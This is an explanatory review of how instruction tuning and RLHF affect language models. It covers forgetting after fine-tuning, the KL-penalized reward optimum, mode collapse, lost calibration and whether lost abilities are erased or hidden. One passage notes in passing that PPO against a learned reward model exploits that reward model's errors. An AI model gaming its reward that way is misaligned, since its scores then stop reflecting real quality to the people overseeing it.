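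A simple network made of two matrices shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is then added to each weight, learning the $n$-th feature changes the expected loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the feature's strength and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Learning the feature removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error. But the noise now has another feature to disturb, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.8, while a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn, so the model may become better before the noise and worse after it.

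Springer and colleagues found that the small models showed the same growing sensitivity to tuning at a fixed learning rate as to random noise. Lower rates reduced the damage, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well. Choosing the best rate for the new task didn't always prevent the damage. After tuning on school mathematics or computer code, for example, the models with the longest pretraining still became worse at predicting web text.

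Rofin and colleagues confirm that later copies of a model forget more but dispute the cause. They argue that lowering the learning rate during pretraining, as developers usually do, lets the model settle where its loss is *sharper*, meaning that the loss rises more steeply when the weights change. In theory, training at a learning rate $\eta$ keeps the sharpness near or below $2/\eta$, so halving the rate doubles the limit.

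Rofin and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Forgetting rose sharply when the learning rate fell, rather than gradually as the model trained on more text. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

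Springer and colleagues had recognized the same problem with OLMo-1B, whose checkpoints came from different points on a falling learning-rate schedule. In their small models, they lowered the rate to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs on such a schedule also include more updates at low rates, so the effect of the number of tokens is still hard to separate from the effect of time spent at low rates.

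Pretraining can also reduce forgetting. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which pretrained networks forgot less than networks trained from scratch, especially after pretraining on larger datasets. Both results could hold if pretraining first builds robust features and later adds weak ones that tuning easily disturbs.

Overtraining probably has little to do with InstructGPT's losses, because GPT-3 read relatively little text for its size.

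| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Harm from longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 300 billion | 1.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-3 6B | 300 billion | 50 | Not tested |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 300 billion | 230 | Not tested |
| OLMo 7B | 3 trillion | 430 | Not observed |
| OLMo 1B | 2.5 trillion | 2,500 | Begins at about this point |

Even the smallest GPT-3 model was trained on less than a tenth as much text per parameter as OLMo-1B had been when the harm began. This view would also predict the largest losses in the smallest GPT-3 model, but the opposite happened under plain PPO. The effect may matter more for recent small models such as Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. But Springer and colleagues leave open whether larger models would eventually show the same harm.

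### What the base model can already do

The LessWrong dispute over whether tuning gave GPT-3 a new capability was partly about what counts as a capability. The claim that GPT-3 could already follow instructions is about what it can produce with the best prompt, while the reply that its output had really changed is about what it produces with ordinary prompts.

OpenAI's results support both explanations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that GPT-3 can answer questions about code and carry out tasks in other languages, but needs more careful prompting than InstructGPT. Labelers preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

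Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had the tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these set the style of an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals. The key facts mostly came where the two models agreed.

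But at each position the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, which made agreement more likely. If the two models had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, they would write the same ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. The differences were also largest near the start, where a few words can determine whether the text becomes an answer or another question. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore make a large difference to the user.

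Lin, Ravichander and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior from base models without tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 graded the outputs for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. The table gives the average grade on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
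|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the weakest base model nearly matched its tuned version, and the two stronger ones did better than theirs. OpenAI's few-shot prompt achieved much less with GPT-3. The newer base models may have been better at using examples, and the URIAL prompt was carefully designed. Its example answers restate the question, list numbered points and end with a summary, a style borrowed from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompt therefore passes on some of what those models had learned from human feedback. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for tuning in every case, particularly for mathematics, coding and interactive agents.

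Tuning that isn't meant to teach instruction following can have a similar effect. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on LIMA's answers with the instructions removed. They also tuned the models on single tasks, such as writing poems from their titles. An automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

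| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so the base models must have learned this in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a model gives an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer. Base Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. Even a good model would not reach 100%, because long answers have lower total probabilities than short ones. The base model can give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one and still not write it, if something else, such as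 repeating the question, has a higher probability than both.

Hewitt and colleagues even produced some instruction following with three handwritten rules and no training. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for each token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a probability from the rules:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With all three, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one reduced this to between 10% and 16%. Such simple rules contain no knowledge of history or cooking, so the content of the answers must come from the base model.

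Llama 2 may have seen instruction data during pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally added such data, and the results were similar. But the rules and most of the single-task models still lost at least about three quarters of their comparisons. It seems easy to get a base model to attempt an answer, but harder to get it to give a good one.

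Instructions also matter more for some tasks. When Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN on inputs and outputs without instructions, it did much worse on unseen tasks. An answer such as "yes" could answer thousands of questions, whereas a recipe for tiramisu shows what was requested. Pretraining may therefore teach a model to match answers to requests more reliably for open-ended writing than for classification.

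None of these experiments explains why reading comprehension or translation gets worse. In one example from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, Mistral 7B was asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. The base model, prompted with URIAL, correctly answered that the company was now called Meta, while the tuned version said the name had not changed. A latent ability to follow instructions can explain why the base model answered at all, but not why the tuned model got it wrong.

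## The case for the training objective

The switch from predicting text to maximizing a score may explain the differences between instruction-tuned models and their base models better than the amount of feedback or the choice of base model does. On this view, OpenAI would have seen much the same differences with ten times the feedback or another base model, as long as it optimized the same objective. If the cause were a shortage of feedback or a fragile base model, more feedback or a more robust base model should have made the differences smaller.

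The argument that the training objective reduces variety is mathematical, because we can work out exactly which model optimizes the objective. The evidence that it also causes lost abilities comes from experiments that compare reinforcement learning with imitation.

### The model that PPO aims for

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the reference model, which is the model that the KL penalty pulls towards, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that response. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

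$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the distribution that achieves the maximum:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$ and substitute it into $J$. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

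$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so no other distribution does better than $\pi^*$.

The exponential gives small differences in reward a large effect. Suppose the reference model has three possible responses, A, B and C, and B earns 0.1 more reward than the other two.

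| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60% | 58.2% | 39.6% | 1.3% |
| B | 1.1 | 30% | 32.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% |
| C | 1.0 | 10% | 9.7% | 6.6% | 0.2% |

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's, the reward model's formula implies that labelers would pick B over A only about 52.5% of the time, yet the optimum gives B nearly all the probability. A real PPO run pushes the model toward this optimum but stops after a fixed number of steps and may end far from it.

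The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model produces each response with the same probability as the people who write the demonstrations, so with unlimited demonstrations it would reproduce all their variety. Unlimited rankings would make $r$ more accurate, but PPO would still not reproduce that variety, because the exponential would magnify whatever small preferences remained. The reward model also scores one response at a time, so a model gets no extra reward for telling a different joke the next time someone asks.

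The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised training and reinforcement learning as minimizing KL divergence in different directions. Supervised training minimizes *forward KL*, which averages over samples from the target distribution and penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything people write. Reinforcement learning minimizes *reverse KL*, which averages over the model's own samples and penalizes it for writing anything that is unlikely under the target distribution.

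The formula also shows why the three possible causes are hard to separate. The result depends on the base model through $\pi_0$, on the feedback through $r$, and on the objective through the exponential and $\beta$.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The formula only covers responses to the prompts used in training, so we can't use it to predict whether training a model with PPO on customers' requests will also make it worse at translation.

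*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* tested this kind of side effect directly. Both trained some models by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning on the same new task, then measured how the models' other skills changed. The reinforcement learning was *on-policy*, meaning the model learned from answers it had just written. The supervised models imitated answers from another source, usually a stronger model.

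For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0, and used no KL penalty. Both methods can trade old skills for new ones, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of existing skills, including HellaSwag and MMLU, hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. The drop was sharpest for mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones.

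Chen and colleagues found much the same with four Llama and Qwen models. Their target tasks were IFEval (which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions), MMLU, and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle). For the two larger models, the table shows the gain in accuracy on the target task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other skills improved slightly.

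| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six cases, the models trained with reinforcement learning gained more and lost less than the supervised models. On IFEval, the supervised models gained more, which may explain some of their larger losses there.

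Several differences between the methods could explain the result, and the two teams ruled out most of them. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the trade-off stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval. *RL's Razor* tested whether the advantage comes from wrong answers, which reinforcement learning trains a model to avoid and imitation never includes. It found that training the model on its own answers protected the old skills instead. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers still caused little forgetting, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much as ordinary supervised training.

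### Why staying close might help

*RL's Razor* explains this by how far training moves the model. Many different models can solve the same new task, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to reach a solution close to where it started. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the closest perfect model drops the starting model's wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. A model that is right a quarter of the time needs to move only $\log 4$, or about 1.4 nats, to get there. Imitating a stronger model's long solutions can move it much further, because it is unlikely to word them that way even where the answer is the same.

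Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this with a small image classifier that they could train to completion thousands of times. They first trained the network to recognize clothes and to label a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity. They then trained it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The size of the changes to the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

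A further experiment complicates the case for the objective. For the digit task, the researchers could calculate the labels that achieve perfect accuracy with the smallest change from the original network. A network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. So imitation isn't harmful in itself. The result depends on which answers the model learns, and the choice between imitation and reinforcement matters mainly because it determines where those answers come from, which is closer to an explanation based on the content of the data.

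Chen and colleagues' results don't fit the distance account perfectly. One of their methods, Self-SFT, has the original model answer every prompt five times and trains it on the correct answers. By the reasoning above, these are the answers of the closest perfect model, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. But after training on MMLU, Self-SFT lowered the smallest Llama's other scores by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for imitating a 70B model and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. The trained model had also moved far from the original, even though the original had generated the training data. Apparently, two passes of training on a fixed set of answers can move a model far from the distribution those answers came from.

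Writing new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting, which suggests that the data has to change as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their smaller models.

Another proposal is that a model is a mixture of separate modes, such as old knowledge and a new skill. In a simulation with two bell curves, imitation stretched the curve for the new skill and took probability from the old one, whereas reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one unchanged. When the simulated model had only one curve, it forgot slightly more under reinforcement learning than under imitation. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the two-curve version when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

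### Why InstructGPT seems to show the opposite

At OpenAI's largest model size, on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own samples, caused larger losses in reading comprehension and translation. This is the opposite of what we would expect if on-policy training protects old skills.

The rewards are probably the most important difference. In the 2025 experiments, a program checks whether each answer is right, and all correct answers earn the same reward. GRPO, the algorithm both teams used, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, so it makes no further change for a prompt once all the model's answers to it are correct. A learned reward model, by contrast, almost always scores one good response above another, so training keeps changing the model, and some of those changes exploit the reward model's errors.

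Lin, Lin and colleagues' experiments on OpenLLaMA support this reading. Their model also learned from its own newly generated responses, but a learned reward model chose among them, and the model still got worse at reading comprehension and translation. But the average scores of Anthropic's larger models didn't drop after RLHF, so a learned reward doesn't always do this much damage, at least on mostly multiple-choice tests.

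The supervised baselines differ just as much. OpenAI's demonstrations covered many kinds of request, but Chen and colleagues trained their supervised models on only one task. After training to imitate solutions to Countdown puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B won 0% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, down from 41.6%. This suggests the model could no longer hold a conversation at all. The 2025 results may therefore overstate the harm from training on a broad set of demonstrations like OpenAI's.

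Both 2025 teams also started from models already tuned to follow instructions, so the new task required a modest change. OpenAI, by contrast, had to turn a model that continues documents into an assistant, and a light round of supervised training had done only part of that work before PPO began. If Chen and colleagues' simulation is a fair guide, reinforcement learning protects less when the target is far from the starting model.

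Training length is a weaker explanation. In Chen and colleagues' IFEval runs, the models generated about 130,000 responses (13,000 prompts, five responses each, two passes), roughly half of InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes. But OpenAI went through its prompts about eight times, and repeated prompts give a model more chances to learn the reward model's quirks.

OpenAI's KL sweep on its 1.3B model is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. If distance from the base model on the new task determines how much a model forgets, a penalty strong enough to keep the model close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts should have restored the benchmark scores, but it never fully did. Distance may predict forgetting less well for a general assistant than for a model trained on a single task.

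### The dispute over mode collapse

People notice the loss of variety when they use a model for open-ended writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Padmakumar and He (2024) that essays written with InstructGPT's help are less diverse in content. Discussion of the causes began earlier, with Conjecture's 2022 post on text-davinci-002.

One test in that post asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favored 97. In another example, the tuned model repeatedly answered the question "are bugs real?" by saying there was no single answer. A commenter who repeated the experiment found that only about 36% of responses began this way, so the example was less extreme than it looked. The post attributed the behavior to RLHF,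 so its argument was about the training stage and, by extension, the objective.

The correction that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitation undercut that argument, but RLHF could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the top-rated outputs in the training data came from a mix of earlier models, probably with very few from base models, but he didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by imitating their outputs.

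In 2023, a second Conjecture post repeated the random-number test on the PPO-trained text-davinci-003, and the strong preference for 97 was gone. The comparison used the correct base model, code-davinci-002, whereas the 2022 post had used the older GPT-3. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy, and four prompts together showed no consistent pattern. The post concluded that RLHF doesn't cause more collapse than supervised tuning, and argued that the KL penalty should keep the model's entropy near that of its reference model.

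The argument about the penalty is weaker than it seems. Moving all the probability from 101 equally likely numbers to a single one creates a KL divergence of $\log 101$, or 4.6 nats. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that reduces the reward by only 0.09 points, which a very slight preference for one number would outweigh.

Next-token entropy can also miss the kind of sameness that readers complain about. The 2022 post describes an early OpenAI model, trained to write cheerful text, whose stories always ended up at a wedding party. Each story could get there through different events, so the model's next-token entropy might still be fairly high.

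### Variety at each training stage

Instead of testing commercial models, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They trained the 7B LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts with summaries and then by PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and measured how much the wording, meaning and logical content varied.

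PPO greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. It made no meaningful difference to the logical measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply one another. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger form of mode collapse, in which the model drifts towards one style whatever the input.

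They also tested *best-of-16 sampling*, which generates 16 summaries of a post with the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary samples from the supervised model. Selecting for high reward therefore can't fully explain why PPO's summaries of different posts grew more alike, and training on the reward must have contributed.

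This result places the cause in the reinforcement learning stage, with two qualifications. Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with the supervised model, not the base model, so their figures don't count any variety already lost in supervised tuning. They also found no meaningful difference with the same measures on instruction following, the task closest to InstructGPT's. They suspect that their measures, designed for short outputs, don't work well on long answers.

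The PPO model's output was narrower, but it wrote better summaries than the supervised model. This was true for Reddit posts and also for news articles, which neither model had trained on. In instruction following, PPO's advantage was clearest on requests with several steps, which were the test least like the training data.

Other evidence makes it hard to attribute the effect to one stage. On InstructGPT's test for social bias, SFT reduced entropy more than PPO did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse. The tuned model can be more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. This fits the mathematics, since imitation copies whatever variety its examples contain. It may also help explain text-davinci-002, because choosing only top-rated outputs narrows a dataset before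 training begins.

### Is the objective designed to collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the training objective causes the narrowing. Under common settings, they say, the optimum concentrates on one kind of high-reward answer, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a narrow model. Replacing PPO with a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

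A weak penalty has this effect when rewards differ slightly, as B's did in the example above. GX-Chen and colleagues add that equal rewards don't solve the problem. In the example, A and C earn the same reward, and A remains six times as likely as C whatever the value of $\beta$. When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, including any imbalance already there.

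GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation that reverse KL favors a single mode while forward KL covers them all. In their analysis, the penalty helps define the target distribution, and with typical settings that target is narrow for both kinds of KL. They propose changing the reward so that every high-reward answer receives substantial probability. For instance, subtracting $\beta\log\pi_0(y)$ from the reward of each good answer would cancel $\pi_0$ in the formula and make A and C equally likely. The change must apply only to good answers, because otherwise improbable nonsense would get the largest bonus. They report that their version improved both output variety and performance in language models and in models that design molecules.

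*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term alone. A model maximizes average reward by always giving its highest-reward answer, and the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by that answer's current probability, so that rare good answers count for more. Each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward.

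*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. The conclusion is true if collapse means that other answers become impossible. But with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the probability of response C in the example falls from 10% to 0.2%, and a user would have to ask hundreds of times to see it.

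One of Kirk and colleagues' findings is hard to explain from the optimum alone. A stronger KL penalty should keep a model closer to its varied supervised version, but when they raised the penalty, its summaries of each post became less varied and lower in quality. PPO in practice must therefore do something the formula leaves out, perhaps because a limited run with noisy samples stops far from the optimum.

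### A preference for familiar text

The reward in the formula comes from people, who may reward sameness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favor the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which summarizes the same work, describes the resulting collapse as a property of the data and not purely of the algorithm.

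The formula shows how such a bias would act. Suppose the reward is a response's true quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

so the bias raises the original probabilities to a higher power. Take three equally good responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.02, the power is 6, and the probabilities become 98.5%, 1.5% and 0.002%. Yet an $\alpha$ of 0.1 is a tiny bias. Between two equally good responses, one twice as likely as the other, labelers would choose the more likely one only 51.7% of the time.

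More feedback of the same kind wouldn't reduce the bias, because a reward model trained on more rankings would only learn it more accurately. Different feedback might, such as rankings from labelers asked to value originality. The training objective matters too, because without the exponential and a small $\beta$, a 51.7% preference would have almost no effect on what the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *Verbalized Sampling*, prompts the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one according to those probabilities. This needs no further training. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did no better than simply asking for many answers. With 50 answers to each of a set of simple questions, the plain request scored 88.6% for coverage with an 8B Llama model and 89.8% with GPT-4o, while the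 original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 79.2% and 68.6%.

Even if asking for a list increases variety, that would be weak evidence about what caused the narrowing. Repetition is an obvious mistake in a list, so the prompt should increase variety whether the narrowing came from labelers' tastes or from the objective. Evidence for typicality bias has to come from human preferences.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

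The same pressure affects how far one can trust a model's probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this, because a model that is too confident or too cautious predicts text less well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became much less so after tuning.

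The objective alone could cause this loss. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% on a group of questions that the model can't distinguish. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which raises its probability from 70% to 99.2%. A was already the more likely answer, so the model's accuracy when it picks the more likely option stays at 70%. GPT-4's average multiple-choice exam score hardly changed with tuning, which fits this pattern.

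Such confidence isn't necessarily a mistake for an assistant. Someone who asks a question usually wants the best answer every time, not a wrong one in 30% of conversations. A well-trained assistant could always say "probably A", expressing its doubt in words. But the model's probabilities would then measure how likely it is to write an answer, no longer how likely that answer is to be true.

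## Whether the lost abilities are erased or hidden

A benchmark score has a similar weakness to those probabilities, because it measures what a model writes, not everything it could write. Plain PPO, for example, may have *erased* part of GPT-3's reading skill from its parameters, or it may have *hidden* that part, leaving it in the parameters but out of reach of the usual prompts.

Whether the lost abilities are erased or hidden helps show which explanation is right. If a model has no room for both old and new skills, tuning has to overwrite something, and the lost abilities should stay lost until someone trains the model on them again. If tuning mostly changes what the model does by default, they should come back with a different prompt or a little training. Tuning without the original training text could either erase abilities or hide them.

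A recovered score shows that an ability survived tuning only if the model regained access to it rather than learning it again. A model trained on thousands of new reading comprehension examples could regain its score even if tuning had erased the ability.

### Tests and controls

Researchers can test for a hidden ability by examining the model's answers, its internal activity, or how quickly it learns, and each test needs a control.

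| Test | Sign that the ability was hidden | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt and leave the parameters alone | The ability returns | A model that never had the ability, with the same prompt |
| Train a simple readout on the network's internal activity | The readout finds the right answer | The same readout on a model that never had the ability |
| Train the tuned model briefly on the old task | The ability returns sooner than a model could learn it | A model that never had the ability, with the same training |

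Without the controls, all of these tests can make an ability that tuning erased look as if it were only hidden. Worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a simple task, a readout can learn to solve the task by itself, and a short round of training may be enough for any model to pick up an easy skill. For facts, another safeguard is to retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on others that can't be worked out from them, such as the birthdays of different people.

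The tests can also show that an ability is still there, but not that it was erased, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between erased and hidden abilities to psychology, which separates the information a person has stored from what they can retrieve. They also cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training a small network on unrelated material brought back associations it seemed to have lost.

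### Changing the prompt

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* puts forward the hypothesis that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the tuning data. One way to write the idea down is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid t,x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $t$ is a task the model might take it for. Tuning could lower the score by changing the first factor, the guess about the task, without touching the second, which is the skill.

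Suppose a base model treats a reading question as a request for an exact phrase 90% of the time and as an invitation to chat 10% of the time. Its answer counts as correct 70% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, so it scores 63.5%. Now suppose tuning multiplies the odds of chatting by 50 and changes nothing else. The model chats 85% of the time, and its score drops to 15%, although its reading ability hasn't changed. A prompt that looks much less like a conversation can reverse the drop. If the base model would treat that prompt as chat only 0.1% of the time, the tuned model does so about 5% of the time and scores 67%.

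The paper first tested its hypothesis in a simplified synthetic setup, where improving on the tuning tasks weakened other abilities from pretraining. Making a task look less like the tuning data, while still requiring the same ability, recovered some of the lost performance. The paper calls this method *conjugate prompting*. Tuning data for real language models is mostly in English, so the paper applied the method by translating prompts into other languages. This recovered the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had reduced.

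Translating the prompt is a good test because it adds no information about how to do the task. Most models are also weaker outside English, so if a translated prompt works better than the original, the model probably still had the ability. But in the synthetic setup, translation recovered only some of the ability, and the rest could have been erased or still hidden.

Prompting in another language might also recover InstructGPT's lost abilities, since more than 96% of OpenAI's feedback data was in English. However, InstructGPT tends to follow instructions in French, which suggests that its tuning carries over to French prompts at least partly. OpenAI published benchmark scores for only one kind of changed prompt, which adds worked examples. The examples restored the largest SFT model's score on DROP but did not recover most of plain PPO's loss on SQuADv2.

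### Looking inside small networks

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a large language model has, so it is hard to say what tuning did to them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using small networks and artificial tasks. In their main experiment, they pretrained a network on strings of letters, with tasks that included counting how often a given letter, such as *a* or *b*, appears in a string. Then they fine-tuned it to count only *b*.

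The fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In some versions, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the number of *a*'s, the shortcut is

$$g(f(x))=f(x)+1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an ability that stays intact. A network with this wrapper gives the wrong number when asked to count *a*, but it still counts *a* correctly while computing its answer.

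They found evidence of such wrappers in networks that had rarely counted *b* during pretraining. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a* but made the network worse at its new task. A linear probe, which is too simple to do much computing itself, could also recover the number of *a*'s from the network's internal activity. When fine-tuning used a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe did worse on some of these networks. Larger updates may therefore damage the original ability instead of only adding a wrapper.

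Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks to count *a*. The networks recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 updates if pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting *b*, but took about 3,000 if *b* had been rare. A control network that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 updates and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The ability to count *a* therefore left a clear trace in the first case, but in the second it shortened the training by only about a third.

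Jain and colleagues also experimented with models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. The control had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist after different numbers of updates. The results are for the tuning method and learning rate that give the fairest comparison, because the fine-tuned model and the control started at the same level.

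| Model | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists in pretraining, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

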